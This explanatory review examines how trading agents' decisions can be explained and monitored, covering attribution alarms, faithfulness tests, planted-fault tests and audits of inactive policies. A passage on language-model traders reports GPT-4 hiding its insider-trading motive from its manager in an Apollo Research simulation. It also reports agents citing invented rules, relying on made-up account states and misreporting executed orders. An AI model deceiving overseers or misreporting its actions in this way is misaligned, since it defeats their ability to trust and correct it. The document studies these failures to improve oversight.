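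Guan and Liu also compared their explanations of the trained policy's decisions with a reference, a linear model fitted using the actual returns, which a trader would learn only later. They measured how closely the policy's input weights correlated with those of the linear model. When they averaged the reference over 20 days, the correlation was 0.09 for a policy trained with PPO, against −0.03 to −0.006 for four conventional prediction models. They interpret this as evidence that the learned policies look further ahead. The evidence is weak, because 0.09 is a very low correlation and each day's figure compares only four pairs of numbers, one for each technical indicator. A live desk would also have to wait 20 days for each comparison.

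In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction Driven by External Knowledge*, Bougie and Ichise (2020) build rules into the agent. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues object that the rules enter before training, so they don't explain later predictions. But in a summary on the website of the Japanese graduate university SOKENDAI (2021), Bougie and Ichise describe extracting a readable chain of reasons for the agent's choice of action. If an agent still uses the rules when it trades, its designers should be able to extract such a chain for a new decision too.

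The 2024 study describes *XPM* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2021) as using a neural network that extracts patterns over time, followed by *class activation mapping*, a technique that shows which parts of an input contributed most to a network's output. The technique normally works on one input at a time, so it doesn't require the input to come from the training data.

All four methods could therefore probably explain at least some trading decisions. Whether an explanation counts as training-time or trading-time depends mainly on the states a desk applies the method to, and much less on which method it uses.

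### The portfolio experiment

De la Rica Escudero and colleagues used PPO to train a policy to divide money among Apple, Adobe, Alibaba, Sony, Visa and cash. Its 20 inputs were the previous day's opening, high, low and closing prices for each stock, and its outputs were the six allocations. They trained it with default settings and 100 passes through data from 2015 and 2016. The trading period was 2017.

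Apple's closing price was the most important input overall. When importance was averaged by company, Apple came first, followed by Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony. Opening and closing prices mattered more on average than highs and lows, but the order differed from stock to stock. The journal version adds that Adobe's opening price ranked second of all 20 inputs and Adobe's high ranked last.

This last result warrants caution because a stock's opening price and its high on the same day are usually close and move together over a year. A model can substitute one for the other, so the division of credit between them may be almost arbitrary. The total credit for Adobe's four prices would be more reliable.

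The researchers used SHAP to chart how each input raised or lowered Apple's allocation over the whole period, and then to isolate the effect of Apple's closing price. To illustrate its use, they imagine an investor who is puzzled that Alibaba's opening price increased the allocation to Apple, but is reassured after remembering that good news about Alibaba lifted the whole technology sector. But the policy received only prices, and the attribution would have been the same without any news. A person who knows the market can probably find a plausible story for almost any attribution.

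The LIME results cover two individual decisions. In one, Apple's allocation was at its maximum of 0.21. Visa's high, Alibaba's close and low, Apple's open and Adobe's close all raised it, and no input lowered it significantly. In the other, Adobe's allocation was 0.16. Visa's low and Alibaba's open raised it, while Apple's low and high reduced it. Apple's closing price, the most important input overall, isn't among the main contributors to Apple's largest allocation. An equal split among six assets would give each 0.167, so even Apple's largest allocation was only about four percentage points above an equal share.

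The LIME figure of 1.02 for Visa's high is described as the input's value in the preprint but as its contribution to Apple's allocation in the journal version. The preprint is almost certainly right. A contribution of 1.02 could not lead to an allocation of 0.21 unless other inputs had large negative contributions, and the researchers found no significant ones. The policy also received prices as ratios, for which 1.02 is an ordinary value.

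According to the journal version, the researchers calculated those ratios by dividing every price by the closing price on the last day of the trading period, where the dataset ends. If that description is accurate, the policy's inputs contained information about where prices would end up, and the policy couldn't have run live in this form because a desk wouldn't yet know that closing price.

### Why this is not yet monitoring

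The experiment shows that a researcher can calculate attributions for decisions made after the training period, but this is not enough to establish that the researcher can use them to tell whether a policy is acting as expected.

The trading period was historical, so nobody had to explain a decision while money was at stake. Both versions describe saving the policy's states and actions during training and using them to build the explainers. The journal version adds that the SHAP values came from a *random forest* (a large set of decision trees whose outputs are averaged) fitted to the policy's states and actions. The SHAP values therefore explain the forest, and they apply to the policy only as far as the forest imitates it accurately.

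A forest fitted to training data copies the policy poorly in a new market because its output stays flat once a price exceeds the highest in its data. If Apple rises 20% above that price, the forest responds as if Apple were still near its old high, while the policy may respond quite differently. The researchers may instead have fitted the forest to the 2017 decisions, but an explanation of a trade in March would then depend on data from December. A desk can avoid both problems by applying SHAP directly to the stored policy.

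The journal version also repeats the SHAP calculation with 50 random seeds, finds almost no variation (variances below 10⁻⁷), and concludes that the explanations are consistent and robust. This suggests that refitting the forest gives similar attributions, but the forest is a copy of the policy and can be wrong in the same way each time. Checking whether an explanation reflects the policy itself requires a different test.

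Above all, the study never states what the policy was expected to do. It has no rule for when an attribution should raise an alarm, and the researchers did not plant a fault to test whether anyone would notice it. If Apple's closing price had suddenly lost all its influence on the policy in June 2017, someone looking at the charts might have noticed, but the method would not have alerted anyone.

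### Turning attributions into an alarm

A desk can build an alarm from attributions in four steps:

1. Calculate a *reference attribution profile*, which is each input's share of the total attribution on normal days.
2. Choose a distance that measures how far a live day's profile is from the reference.
3. Set a threshold from normal days that the desk left out of the reference.
4. Fix a computing budget, which determines how many decisions to explain and how precisely.

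For the invented agent, suppose an update sets the clock input one hour ahead. The market is open from 9:30 to 16:00, and the agent normally starts closing its position at 15:30. Now it receives "15:30" at 14:30 and starts an hour early. Time of day normally has an average attribution of 0.39 in the last 30 minutes and almost none before that, which gives 0.03 over the whole day. With the fault it matters for 90 minutes, so the average rises to 0.09. To keep the example simple, the other attributions stay the same:

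| Input | Normal average | Normal share | Average with fault | Share with fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy signal | 0.30 | 50% | 0.30 | 45% |
| Current position | 0.18 | 30% | 0.18 | 27% |
| Volatility | 0.09 | 15% | 0.09 | 14% |
| Time of day | 0.03 | 5% | 0.09 | 14% |

A simple distance between the live shares pᵢ and the reference shares qᵢ is

d = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which is 0.086 here. If the desk has 250 normal days outside the reference and d exceeded 0.06 on only two or three of them, a threshold of 0.06 gives about a 1% chance of a false alarm per day. The faulty day exceeds it. The profile also shows where to look, because time of day is the only input whose share has risen.

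The desk should monitor the total attribution as well as each input's share. If the agent stops responding to its inputs, all the attributions may shrink in proportion and leave the shares unchanged. The desk should also check the direction of the response to each input. The background states must stay fixed. If the desk replaces them every week with recent data, the attributions will move even when the policy receives the same states and takes the same actions.

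### What the profile adds to other monitors

With a fixed background, a frozen policy's attribution profile, like its actions, can change only because of new states or a fault. Unlike an input monitor, the profile shows how much each change in the states matters to the policy. If the spread doubles but the agent hardly uses it, an input monitor raises an alarm while the profile barely changes. Comparing the two can help the desk decide which input alarms to investigate first.

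Attribution can also help when an input has changed but the actions have not. If volatility has doubled and its attribution is still close to zero, the policy isn't responding to volatility, and the desk can ask whether it should.

Other faults leave the profile unchanged. In the earlier example adapted from Wibowo and colleagues, where a reversed buy signal hid a reversed market, the attributions would look as normal as the inputs and actions. Simple checks can also find a fault sooner. Comparing the agent's clock input with the real time would reveal the one-hour error at the opening, five hours before the agent started closing its position early. The profile is most useful for faults that nobody thought to write a check for.

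When a policy keeps learning or the desk replaces it with a retrained one, attributions can change even if the market doesn't. The desk can isolate this effect by computing attributions for the old and new versions on the same recorded states with the same background. Any difference then comes from what the policy has learned.

Three trading studies from 2025 contain parts of such a monitor. The stable, readable weights in Abate and colleagues' electricity trader could serve as a reference profile. Zhang's Tail-Safe has thresholds and owners, but explains only the limit layer's corrections. The 2025 version of the portfolio study adds the test with 50 seeds. None of the three sets an alarm on attributions, so they provide no evidence of how many faults such an alarm would catch or how often it would be false.

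### The computing budget

The computation needed for exact SHAP values doubles with each additional input. The invented agent has four inputs, which form 16 possible subsets. With 100 background states, explaining one decision takes 1,600 runs of the policy. If a run takes a tenth of a millisecond, explaining all 390 of the day's decisions takes about a minute.

A policy with 20 inputs, like the one in the portfolio study, has 1,048,576 sets. At the same speed, a single exact explanation would take almost three hours. Three approaches make the cost manageable:

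- Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of the sets. With 2,000 sets, one explanation takes about 20 seconds, but the result contains sampling noise, which the alarm threshold has to allow for.
- The desk can treat the four prices of each stock as one input. This leaves five inputs and 32 sets, which take about a third of a second. It also avoids dividing credit among near-identical prices, and SHAP no longer combines one day's high with another day's low.
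- The desk can explain only some of the decisions. For a market maker with four inputs and a million decisions a day, explaining all of them would take 44 hours of computing per day. A random sample of 1,000 takes under three minutes, and the standard error of each average attribution is then only about 3% of the standard deviation between decisions.

LIME is faster than SHAP, and De la Rica Escudero and colleagues suggest it where efficiency matters, but monitoring rarely requires an explanation before the order goes out. A monitor can work through the log a few minutes after the trades, while fixed limits block dangerous orders immediately.

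*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations need to be fast, clear and concise once an agent is in use, whereas developers can work with complex and exhaustive ones. A trader who receives an alert has limited time and probably needs one line, such as "time of day: normally 5% of attribution, today 14%", with the full profile available to whoever investigates.

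A desk can also run the test that the portfolio study lacks. It can take 20 recorded days, set the clock input an hour ahead from the eleventh day, and run the stored policy through them in a simulator that updates its position after each decision. It then counts the days until the attribution alarm and the CUSUM on the hold rate each respond, and repeats the test with other faults, such as a frozen volatility input or a reversed buy signal. If the CUSUM is faster every time at the same rate of false alarms, the desk does not need an attribution alarm and can calculate attributions only for decisions that another monitor has already flagged.

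## Testing whether an explanation can be believed

An attribution helps someone investigate a trade only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the decision. An explanation can be *plausible*, meaning that it makes sense to the reader, without being faithful. In the earlier example, a clock error made the invented agent start closing its position an hour early, at 14:30. A faithful explanation would attribute this to the time of day, which looks absurd at 14:30. Attributing it to falling prices would be more plausible but wrong.

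*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on written explanations of what happens inside language models, similarly defines a faithful explanation as one that assigns an internal state the role it actually plays in producing the output. The paper describes a clause in one explanation as "riding free" because a test of the rest of the explanation gives that clause no support.

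In the portfolio study by de la Rica Escudero and colleagues, good news about Alibaba reassures an imagined investor. A desk can check whether Alibaba's opening price raised Apple's allocation by running the policy with a different price, but this can't test the part of the explanation about the news. The investor could also have explained the opposite result, a lower allocation to Apple, by saying that money was moving from Apple to Alibaba.

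Parts of the story can be tested. The input was the previous day's opening price, so news released after that opening can't have affected it. And if the policy responds to moves across the technology sector, as the investor concludes, Alibaba's price should matter more on days when Apple and Adobe rose with it than on days when it rose alone. The researchers tested neither prediction and left studies with real investors to future work.

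Researchers, too, often offer an explanation without testing it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how papers on game-playing agents use *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of them came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could prove this wrong.

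### How attributions mislead on market data

Market inputs often carry almost the same information as each other, which makes attributions hard to interpret. Suppose a policy receives today's returns on two funds, A and B, that hold the same shares, so the two returns are always equal. The policy outputs its position as a share of its money. All five formulas in the table give the same position whenever the two returns are equal, such as 0.20 when both funds are up 2%. The SHAP values use a single background state in which both returns are zero.

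| Policy's formula | Credit to A | Credit to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10A | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10B | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5A + 5B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20A − 10B | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 5A + 5B + 30 · max(A − B, 0) | 0.40 | −0.20 |

All five formulas earn the same reward in every training state, so training does not favor any of them. The division of credit between A and B is therefore an accident of the training run. A reviewer who reads that fund B reduced the position might look for bad news about B, even though B did exactly what A did.

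The last formula has another problem. To calculate A's contribution, SHAP also runs the policy with A up 2% and B unchanged, a market state that can't occur. The formula returns 0.70 there. Training never tested that response, but it accounts for the whole difference between this formula's attributions and those for 5A + 5B.

If the desk treats the two funds as one input, that input receives 0.20 under all five formulas. The separate values still give some indication of what would happen if a data feed failed. If B's feed froze at zero while A rose 2%, 5A + 5B would give a position of 0.10 and 20A − 10B would give 0.40.

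The background can reverse the sign of an attribution. For 5A + 5B, suppose both funds are up 3% in the background state. The policy's output there is 0.30, higher than today's 0.20, so each fund receives −0.05 instead of the +0.10 it receives against a flat day. Both results are correct, because the policy holds more today than on a flat day but less than in a rally. A reader needs to know the background to tell which of these differences the attributions explain.

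Repeated runs of LIME can give different explanations because LIME alters the inputs at random. Suppose again that the invented agent goes long whenever its buy signal is above 0.6, and the signal is now 0.8. If the alterations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2.3% of the altered copies fall below 0.6. With 50 copies, about 32% of runs have none below 0.6 and give the signal a coefficient of zero, while the rest give it a positive one. With 5,000 copies, a typical run has about 114 below 0.6, and the coefficient is nearly the same from run to run.

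Agreement between runs is not enough, though, because runs that alter the signal too little all agree on the same misleading zero.

### Testing explanations by changing the inputs

A desk can test an attribution by using it to predict what will happen when an input changes. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. They can also remove the inputs ranked as unimportant, which should make little difference.

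A trading policy's profit is too noisy for this comparison, but the desk can count how often the policy's action changes. Suppose the desk takes 1,000 recorded states and replaces the buy signal in each with the signal from another minute, and the action changes in 240 of them. When it replaces volatility instead, the action changes in 30. An explanation that ranks volatility above the buy signal is probably wrong about what drives the agent's actions. Some replacements will create unlikely states, so the desk should look at the states behind a large difference before relying on it.

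*D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving agent's choice by pointing to logged bad experiences with an alternative action. To test the explanation, the researchers remove those experiences and check whether the agent now chooses the alternative. As a control, they remove the same number of other bad experiences at random, which should leave the decision unchanged. They also let the changed decision play out to see whether it alters the driving. A trading desk could run similar tests by replacing the explanation's top-ranked input, then a randomly chosen one, and simulating the rest of the day after each change.

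Atrey and colleagues used experiments of this kind to test three popular interpretations of saliency maps. They changed the game's state and had the game redraw the screen, so the agent never saw a partly erased image.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel that forms in the wall, and many people infer that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways. The highlight on the tunnel weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the highlight depended on the tunnel's position, it doesn't support the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels.

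In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, enemies' distance from the player had no consistent relationship with their saliency across 1,000 recorded frames, even though nearby enemies had seemed more salient to people. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had an effect close to zero.

The displayed score in Amidar was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers reset the score at intervals, randomised it, held it constant, or made it count down. The agent earned less, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27.

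This result is a warning for anyone who plans to monitor attributions, because an alarm based on saliency would have missed a fault that was killing the agent. The evidence is limited, however, because the experiments covered only one type of agent in two games and used saliency maps for image inputs. SHAP might do better on a policy with four numerical inputs.

A desk can make its own changes realistic by altering the raw market data and then recalculating every input. For the invented agent, it could add buy orders to a recorded order book and recompute the buy signal and anything else that depends on the book. The desk can also ask for *counterfactual explanations*, which identify a change in the input that would have changed the action, such as "the agent would have stayed flat with a buy signal below 0.6". It can easily check such a claim by running the stored policy a few times. According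 to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have produced relatively few methods that give counterfactual explanations for learned agents.

### Whether explanations help people find faults

A person can misunderstand even a faithful explanation. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) studied whether short video summaries help people judge learned agents in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on floating logs. One agent played well. Another could see cars from farther away, which made it more cautious on the road. The third lost twice as much reward for dying in the river as it gained for reaching the far side, and it never got across.

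The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. They made summaries in eleven ways, and each participant saw six of these for all three agents. Participants judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, and how good it was overall.

Summaries that showed agents only in favourable situations or only in hard ones gave people wrong expectations. Clips of hard situations made the best agent look worse than it was, and could lead people to believe that all the agents failed equally. A mix of common and rare situations worked better, but a summary with one clip of every kind did not, perhaps because the variety confused people.

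The type of summary had no significant overall effect on participants' confidence, so people who saw a misleading summary were about as sure of their answers as those who saw a good one.

None of the eleven summaries showed participants what was wrong with the agent that avoided the river. They thought it needed practice everywhere, but the researchers knew its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs because they had built that limitation into it. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the agent's behaviour was too monotonous for the summaries to show anything distinctive. A trading agent that holds no position all day would pose the same problem.

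A trading desk that reviews only the five best and five worst trades of the week may form similarly wrong expectations. For the invented agent, this review would omit the 273 minutes a day when it keeps its position, including any when it should have traded. A better sample would include random minutes, some rare states, and some large gains and losses. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest showing overall performance figures next to the highlights, which would also help here. Their participants watched a familiar kind of game and thought the players were human, so the study doesn't show how well traders would read a SHAP chart.

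*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends asking people questions that have correct answers, such as what the agent will do next or what goal it is pursuing. Asking traders whether they find a chart helpful wouldn't show whether the explanation can be believed. A desk could instead show them an explanation of the agent's purchase at 10:42, ask what the agent would have done with a weaker signal, and check their answers by running the stored policy on that signal.

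### Agents that give their reasons in words

A trading agent built on a language model can write a reason for each decision, but that reason is another output of the model and may not be what led to the trade. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' stated plans can be plausible justifications that don't determine what happens.

A trading agent can give a false account of why it made a trade. In a 2023 simulation, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a stock portfolio and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The scenario made clear that management disapproved of insider trading, but GPT-4 traded on the tip and then hid this reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now several generations old and the scenario deliberately put it under pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often current agents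 would do the same.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded cryptocurrency with real money for 21 days, all using the same language model. In tests before launch, 57% of sell decisions cited rules that didn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The operators reduced this to 3% by rewriting the instructions. The new instructions also forbade invented rules, so some agents may have stopped mentioning such rules without changing how they traded, which the percentages alone can't rule out.

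How often an agent's reasoning mentions a factor can also depend on where that factor appears in the instructions. When the operators moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, keeping the model, wording and market the same, the share of reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. The stated reason seems to have been somewhat connected to behaviour, because the operators also found agents that declined to trade after reading about fees first.

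Barton and colleagues report another test in which the models' stated reasons missed a cause. They reconstructed trading situations and rotated the coins' names while keeping the market statistics the same, using 383 names and 18,560 model calls. The models chose coins with animal names more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) applies the same logic in a general test, which counts an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a change to the input that changed the decision. Barton and colleagues ran the trading system themselves, in a market of twelve highly speculative coins, so an independent test in an ordinary market would be valuable.

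Apparent mismatches between words and actions can have innocent causes. In *FIDES-Live*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) audited ten language models that traded cryptocurrencies at live prices without real money, over eight days in September and October 2026. Agents could attach promises to their decisions, such as keeping a minimum share of their money in cash. They kept 97.56% of their promises when they proposed no orders and 62.63% when they proposed orders.

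Most of this gap comes from the limits placed on the agents. In 87 of the 219 rounds with orders, a fixed check blocked the entire proposal, so the portfolio did not change and 94 of the 131 promises about its new composition failed. In the other 132 rounds the orders went through, and the agents kept 139 of 150 promises, or 93%. An overseer who saw only the overall 62.63% would probably think much worse of the agents than the evidence justifies.

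Tian and colleagues also checked whether agents correctly reported what had just happened in their accounts. DeepSeek V3.2 gave valid decisions 98.73% of the time, but only 14.33% of its reports passed. One report had the right cash and holdings and stated that no orders had been executed, but listed two filled orders. Across all models, the checking program could not read more than half of the failed reports. The audit did not compare the agents' written rationales with their orders, so it doesn't measure whether those rationales were faithful.

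Some of the false reasons agents give are easy to catch with ordinary records. In *ReguSim* (2026), which simulates compliance with trading rules, one agent noted that a price had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit, but still claimed that its sell order complied with every rule. The simulated exchange rejected the order. *LiveMACE* (2026) describes a complete argument for compliance that relied on an account state the agent had made up. Comparing that argument with the broker's record would expose the error.

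Other results are more favourable. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran simulated markets with agents based on 14 language models. Before each round of orders, the agents wrote down their observations and plans and forecast prices. Their written reasoning was consistent with both their forecasts and their trades, and they were more likely to place a buy order when they had written that they intended to buy. Their forecasts and trades were also more closely linked than studies usually find for human investors. The text is therefore useful for predicting what an agent will do, but this doesn't prove that the text is faithful. For instance, a coin's name could influence both the plan and the order without being mentioned in the text.

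*RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it agrees with the answer and also affects it. To test for an effect, it gives the model altered reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares decisions made after the full reasoning, a shortened version, and neutral filler text. If all three lead to the same decision, the content of the reasoning probably had little influence. A trading desk could run both tests on stored decisions.

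In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), delaying the agents' trades worsened their results, which suggests that their decisions depended on current market signals. The paper then used another language model to label whether each explanation mentioned news, past prices or the portfolio. Because these labels only describe the text, they can't show which of the three inputs affected a trade.

Written reasoning is *monitorable* if a reader can use it to anticipate or detect bad behaviour, even if it isn't completely faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that language models' explanations of their own behaviour help predict what they will do. It also criticises a common older test that plants a misleading cue in a question and checks whether the model reports using it. Newer models are influenced by such cues less often, so the test has fewer cases to measure. A good result could mean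 that a model reports its reasons accurately or only that the cue had no effect.

A perfectly faithful reason can still be a bad one. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), some agents accepted a counterparty's invented claim that an item was scarce and gave that claim as their reason to proceed. A faithfulness score alone doesn't flag these cases, but a person reading the reason could if they checked whether the claim was true.

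Desks can make an agent's explanations easier to check by asking for them in a fixed format. The agents in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) must list numbered claims, each with its evidence, assumptions, confidence and the findings that would disprove it. They must also cite the claims that support each position. Software can then compare factual claims with market and account records, leaving people to judge the rest. Even so, an agent may have traded for a reason it didn't list.

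### The planted-fault test

A faithful explanation doesn't improve oversight if a simpler monitor already catches the same problems. The earlier test with a shifted clock compared an attribution alarm with a CUSUM on the hold rate, one fault at a time. A fuller version plants known faults in several copies of the policy and also checks whether explanations help reviewers find them:

1. Make several copies of the policy and its surrounding software, and put one fault in most of them. Leave some copies healthy, so that reviewers can't assume every copy is broken.
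2. Write down what a faithful explanation should show for each fault before running anything.
3. Set the attribution alarm and the action monitor, here the CUSUM, to the same false-alarm rate, using healthy days that neither has seen before.
4. Run the copies through the same recorded days in the simulator, starting the faults on different days, and record which faults each monitor catches and how soon.
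5. Ask reviewers to diagnose the copies without telling them which faults they contain. Give half of the reviewers only the logs and the action monitor's results, and give the other half the explanations as well. Record correct diagnoses, healthy copies that reviewers call faulty, and the time taken.

The faults should include some that favour each method. These would suit the invented agent:

| Planted fault | What a faithful explanation should show | What the action monitor should show |
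| --- | --- | --- |
| Volatility input stuck at its value from the opening | Credit for volatility barely changes during the day | Hold rates in quiet and busy minutes become more alike |
| Copy retrained on false data in which prices always rise after 14:00 | Time of day gains credit around 14:00 | More purchases around 14:00 |
| Copy that takes its buy signal from two identical feeds, using 20A − 10B | Large credits with opposite signs for the two feeds | Nothing until the feeds differ |
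| No fault, only a new random seed in training | No alarm | No alarm |

The copy with two feeds is the best case for explanations, because its actions stay normal until one feed fails. But a tester who thinks of this fault could find it directly by making the feeds differ in the simulator. The healthy copy is needed to check for false alarms, because retraining with a new seed can shift attribution between similar inputs, and an attribution alarm may then flag a harmless new version as faulty.

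The comparison is fair only if both monitors have the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the attribution alarm flags 80% of faulty days and 10% of normal ones, while the action monitor flags 60% of faulty days and 1% of normal ones. If each monitor's scores are normally distributed and a fault raises the average without changing the spread, the action monitor is better at both false-alarm rates. It would flag 90% of faulty days if the desk loosened it until it also flagged 10% of normal ones, and the attribution alarm would flag only 42% of faulty days if the desk tightened it to a 1% false-alarm rate.

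The test with reviewers can require many cases. Suppose reviewers find the right fault in 50% of cases without explanations and 70% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, with a 5% chance of a false positive, the desk needs about 74 cases in each group. If each reviewer handles several cases, the desk needs more, because some reviewers are better than others. But a desk may care more about diagnosing faults than detecting them, and an explanation that never triggers an alarm could still save hours of diagnosis after the action monitor has triggered one.

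None of the trading studies by De la Rica Escudero, Abate, Zhang, Barton, Tian and their colleagues includes this comparison, though a firm may have made one without publishing it. In a smaller, related test, Tian and colleagues gave their audit program 36 cases, including altered balances and wrong order counts, and it handled all of them correctly. This shows that the program can catch false statements about an account, but it doesn't test explanations of why an agent traded.

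Option hedging would be a practical place to start. Fathi and Hientzsch chose a simple simulated market so that they could study their hedging agents in detail. The simulator can produce as many price paths as a tester needs, and without transaction costs, the delta hedge is a nearly optimal benchmark. A tester could give one copy of a hedging agent the wrong time to expiry and check whether reviewers with attributions identify the faulty input sooner than reviewers who see only the trades.

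## Deciding whether a flagged decision was a mistake

After an alert in live trading, nobody knows whether the policy is faulty, unlike in a planted-fault test, where the tester knows which copies are faulty. An odd decision can have several innocent explanations, and the desk should rule these out before concluding that the policy is at fault.

### The order of an investigation

Each step relies on the ones before it, and the first two are usually the quickest:

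1. *Confirm the data.* Compare the logged inputs with the exchange's and the broker's own records. If they differ, fix the data first.
2. *Replay the decision.* Run the stored policy on the logged state to rule out a software fault.
3. *Check whether the state was familiar.* Use the range and distance checks described earlier. If the state is unfamiliar, there will be few similar cases for the next step.
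4. *Compare the alternatives.* Estimate what each permitted action was worth, using only information that was available at the time.
5. *Judge the policy.* Decide whether the action was reasonable, and whether a different policy would do better.

If a desk skipped to the fourth step after the one-hour clock error described earlier, it might find that the invented agent's early sales lost money and retrain a policy that had nothing wrong with it.

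### Why a losing trade proves little

A good decision can easily lose money, and a bad one can make money by luck. In the simulated market that Zeng and colleagues built for their audit of inactive policies, the next return is a multiple of a hidden signal plus random noise. When the signal is one standard deviation above its average, the expected return equals one standard deviation of the noise. Few real signals are that strong, but even with this one, a trader who correctly goes long loses money in 16% of such steps before costs. When the signal is half as strong, the share rises to 31%.

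Real orders are even noisier. AHL Partners, a London hedge fund, randomly assigned orders within a set size range to a human trader or an algorithm, so neither systematically received the harder orders. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) analyses 2,271 of these orders from ten stock-index futures markets. It compares the two methods by *slippage*, which measures how much worse an order's average price is than the market's mid-price.

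Only two of the ten markets showed a clear difference between the two trading methods in slippage on the order itself. In one of the others, 252 orders gave an estimated difference of 0.52 basis points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 63% of the time. With all ten markets pooled, the difference was 1.11 basis points, which was unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The fund did not reveal which method was the algorithm. Since 252 orders were too few to show a clear difference between the methods in that market, the result of a single order is almost no evidence of whether the decision behind it was good.

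### Comparing inactive policies with an optimal reference

A better approach is to compare the decision with the best available alternative, but the result depends on the assumptions used to define "best". Zeng and colleagues studied this for one kind of suspected mistake, in which a policy keeps its position when an optimal reference would trade.

They trained 50 policies with PPO, each from a different random seed, and froze them. Each policy received its current position and a noisy reading of the hidden signal, and could be long one unit, flat or short one unit. In the main test, which they call unit noise, the noise in the reading varied as much as the signal. Trading was expensive. Changing the position by one unit cost about 1.2 standard deviations of the return noise, while a perfectly informed trader would earn about 0.8 standard deviations per step before costs.

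The reference used the market's equations and the whole history of readings. Zeng and colleagues counted a state as a missed opportunity if the reference assigned a higher value to trading than to keeping the position, but the policy had a more than 90% probability of keeping it. The *missed advantage* is the value of trading minus the value of keeping the position. They flagged a policy if the missed advantage from all its missed opportunities was more than 10% of the total advantage available from trading.

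A disagreement in a state that the policy never visits has no effect, so each state was weighted by how often the policy visits it. At unit noise, 49 of the 50 policies were flagged.

Weighting the states by visits also made the flags less sensitive to the 10% cutoff. In a separate test in which policies received the signal without noise, 11 of 50 were flagged at that cutoff, with or without the weighting. When Zeng and colleagues raised the cutoff to 20%, all 11 were still flagged with the weighting, but only one was without it.

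The reference can spot opportunities that the policy can't, because it uses the whole history of readings while the policy sees only the latest one. At unit noise, the latest reading explains half of the variance in the signal, and the best estimate from the whole history explains about 70%. To remove this advantage, Zeng and colleagues averaged the reference's values over all histories that would look identical to the policy. This reduced the number of flagged policies to 38. The average shortfall per decision, as scored by the reference, was 0.293. Missing information accounted for 0.099 of it, and the other 0.193 remained when both had the same information.

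Counting flags can hide how serious the problem is. When Zeng and colleagues trained new policies that saw the last eight readings, the number of flagged policies also fell to 38, but the average missed advantage rose slightly, from 0.243 to 0.252. Policies given the best estimate from the whole history did better on both measures, with 23 flagged and an average missed advantage of 0.127.

The reference's values assume that it also makes all later decisions, so they don't show whether changing one action would help. For the third stage, Zeng and colleagues calculated the value of making the trade the reference preferred and then resuming the old policy right after it. Among the 38 policies still flagged, this reversed 99.3% of the missed advantage. In almost all the cases that had looked costly, trading once and then returning to the old policy was worse than not trading.

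Finally, they replaced each policy entirely with a rule that always took the action with the highest reference value, averaged over what the policy could see. All 50 replacements did better than the original policies, by an average of 0.245 per step.

Two other replacement rules gained less on average. The first chose the best action in each state on the assumption that the old policy would then resume. It also improved all 50 policies, but by an average of only 0.024, a tenth as much. A desk that corrects only the decisions that look wrong when judged one at a time could therefore miss most of the possible gain. The second rule used the reference's values without weighting them by the states that each policy visits. It gained 0.200 on average but improved only 39 of the 50 policies, so a replacement that helps on average can still make a particular policy worse.

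### Why one trade can hurt when a new policy helps

The last two results concern different changes, so both can be true even though they seem to conflict. A simple case with roughly the same costs and signal shows how.

Suppose an old policy never buys when it is flat, and sells immediately if it finds itself long. The signal is now one standard deviation above average, so holding one unit earns an expected 1.00 in the first step. The signal fades by a tenth per step, so the expected return falls to 0.90, then 0.81, and so on. A new rule buys now, holds for ten steps and then sells. The last column below gives the value of each choice by the new rule, compared with the old policy's choice, if the old policy takes over in the next step:

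| Step | New rule | Old policy | Value of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Buys | Stays flat | 1.00 − 1.20 − 1.20 = −1.40 |
| 2 | Keeps the position | Sells | +0.90 |
| 3 | Keeps the position | Sells | +0.81 |
| 4–10 | Keeps the position | Sells | +3.80 in total |
| All | | | +4.11 |

The first purchase looks like a mistake because the old policy would sell one step later and pay the trading cost twice. The new rule pays the same two costs but earns ten steps of returns. Its profit comes from decisions made while it is long, in states the old policy never reaches. The 50 policies in the audit may not have failed in exactly this way.

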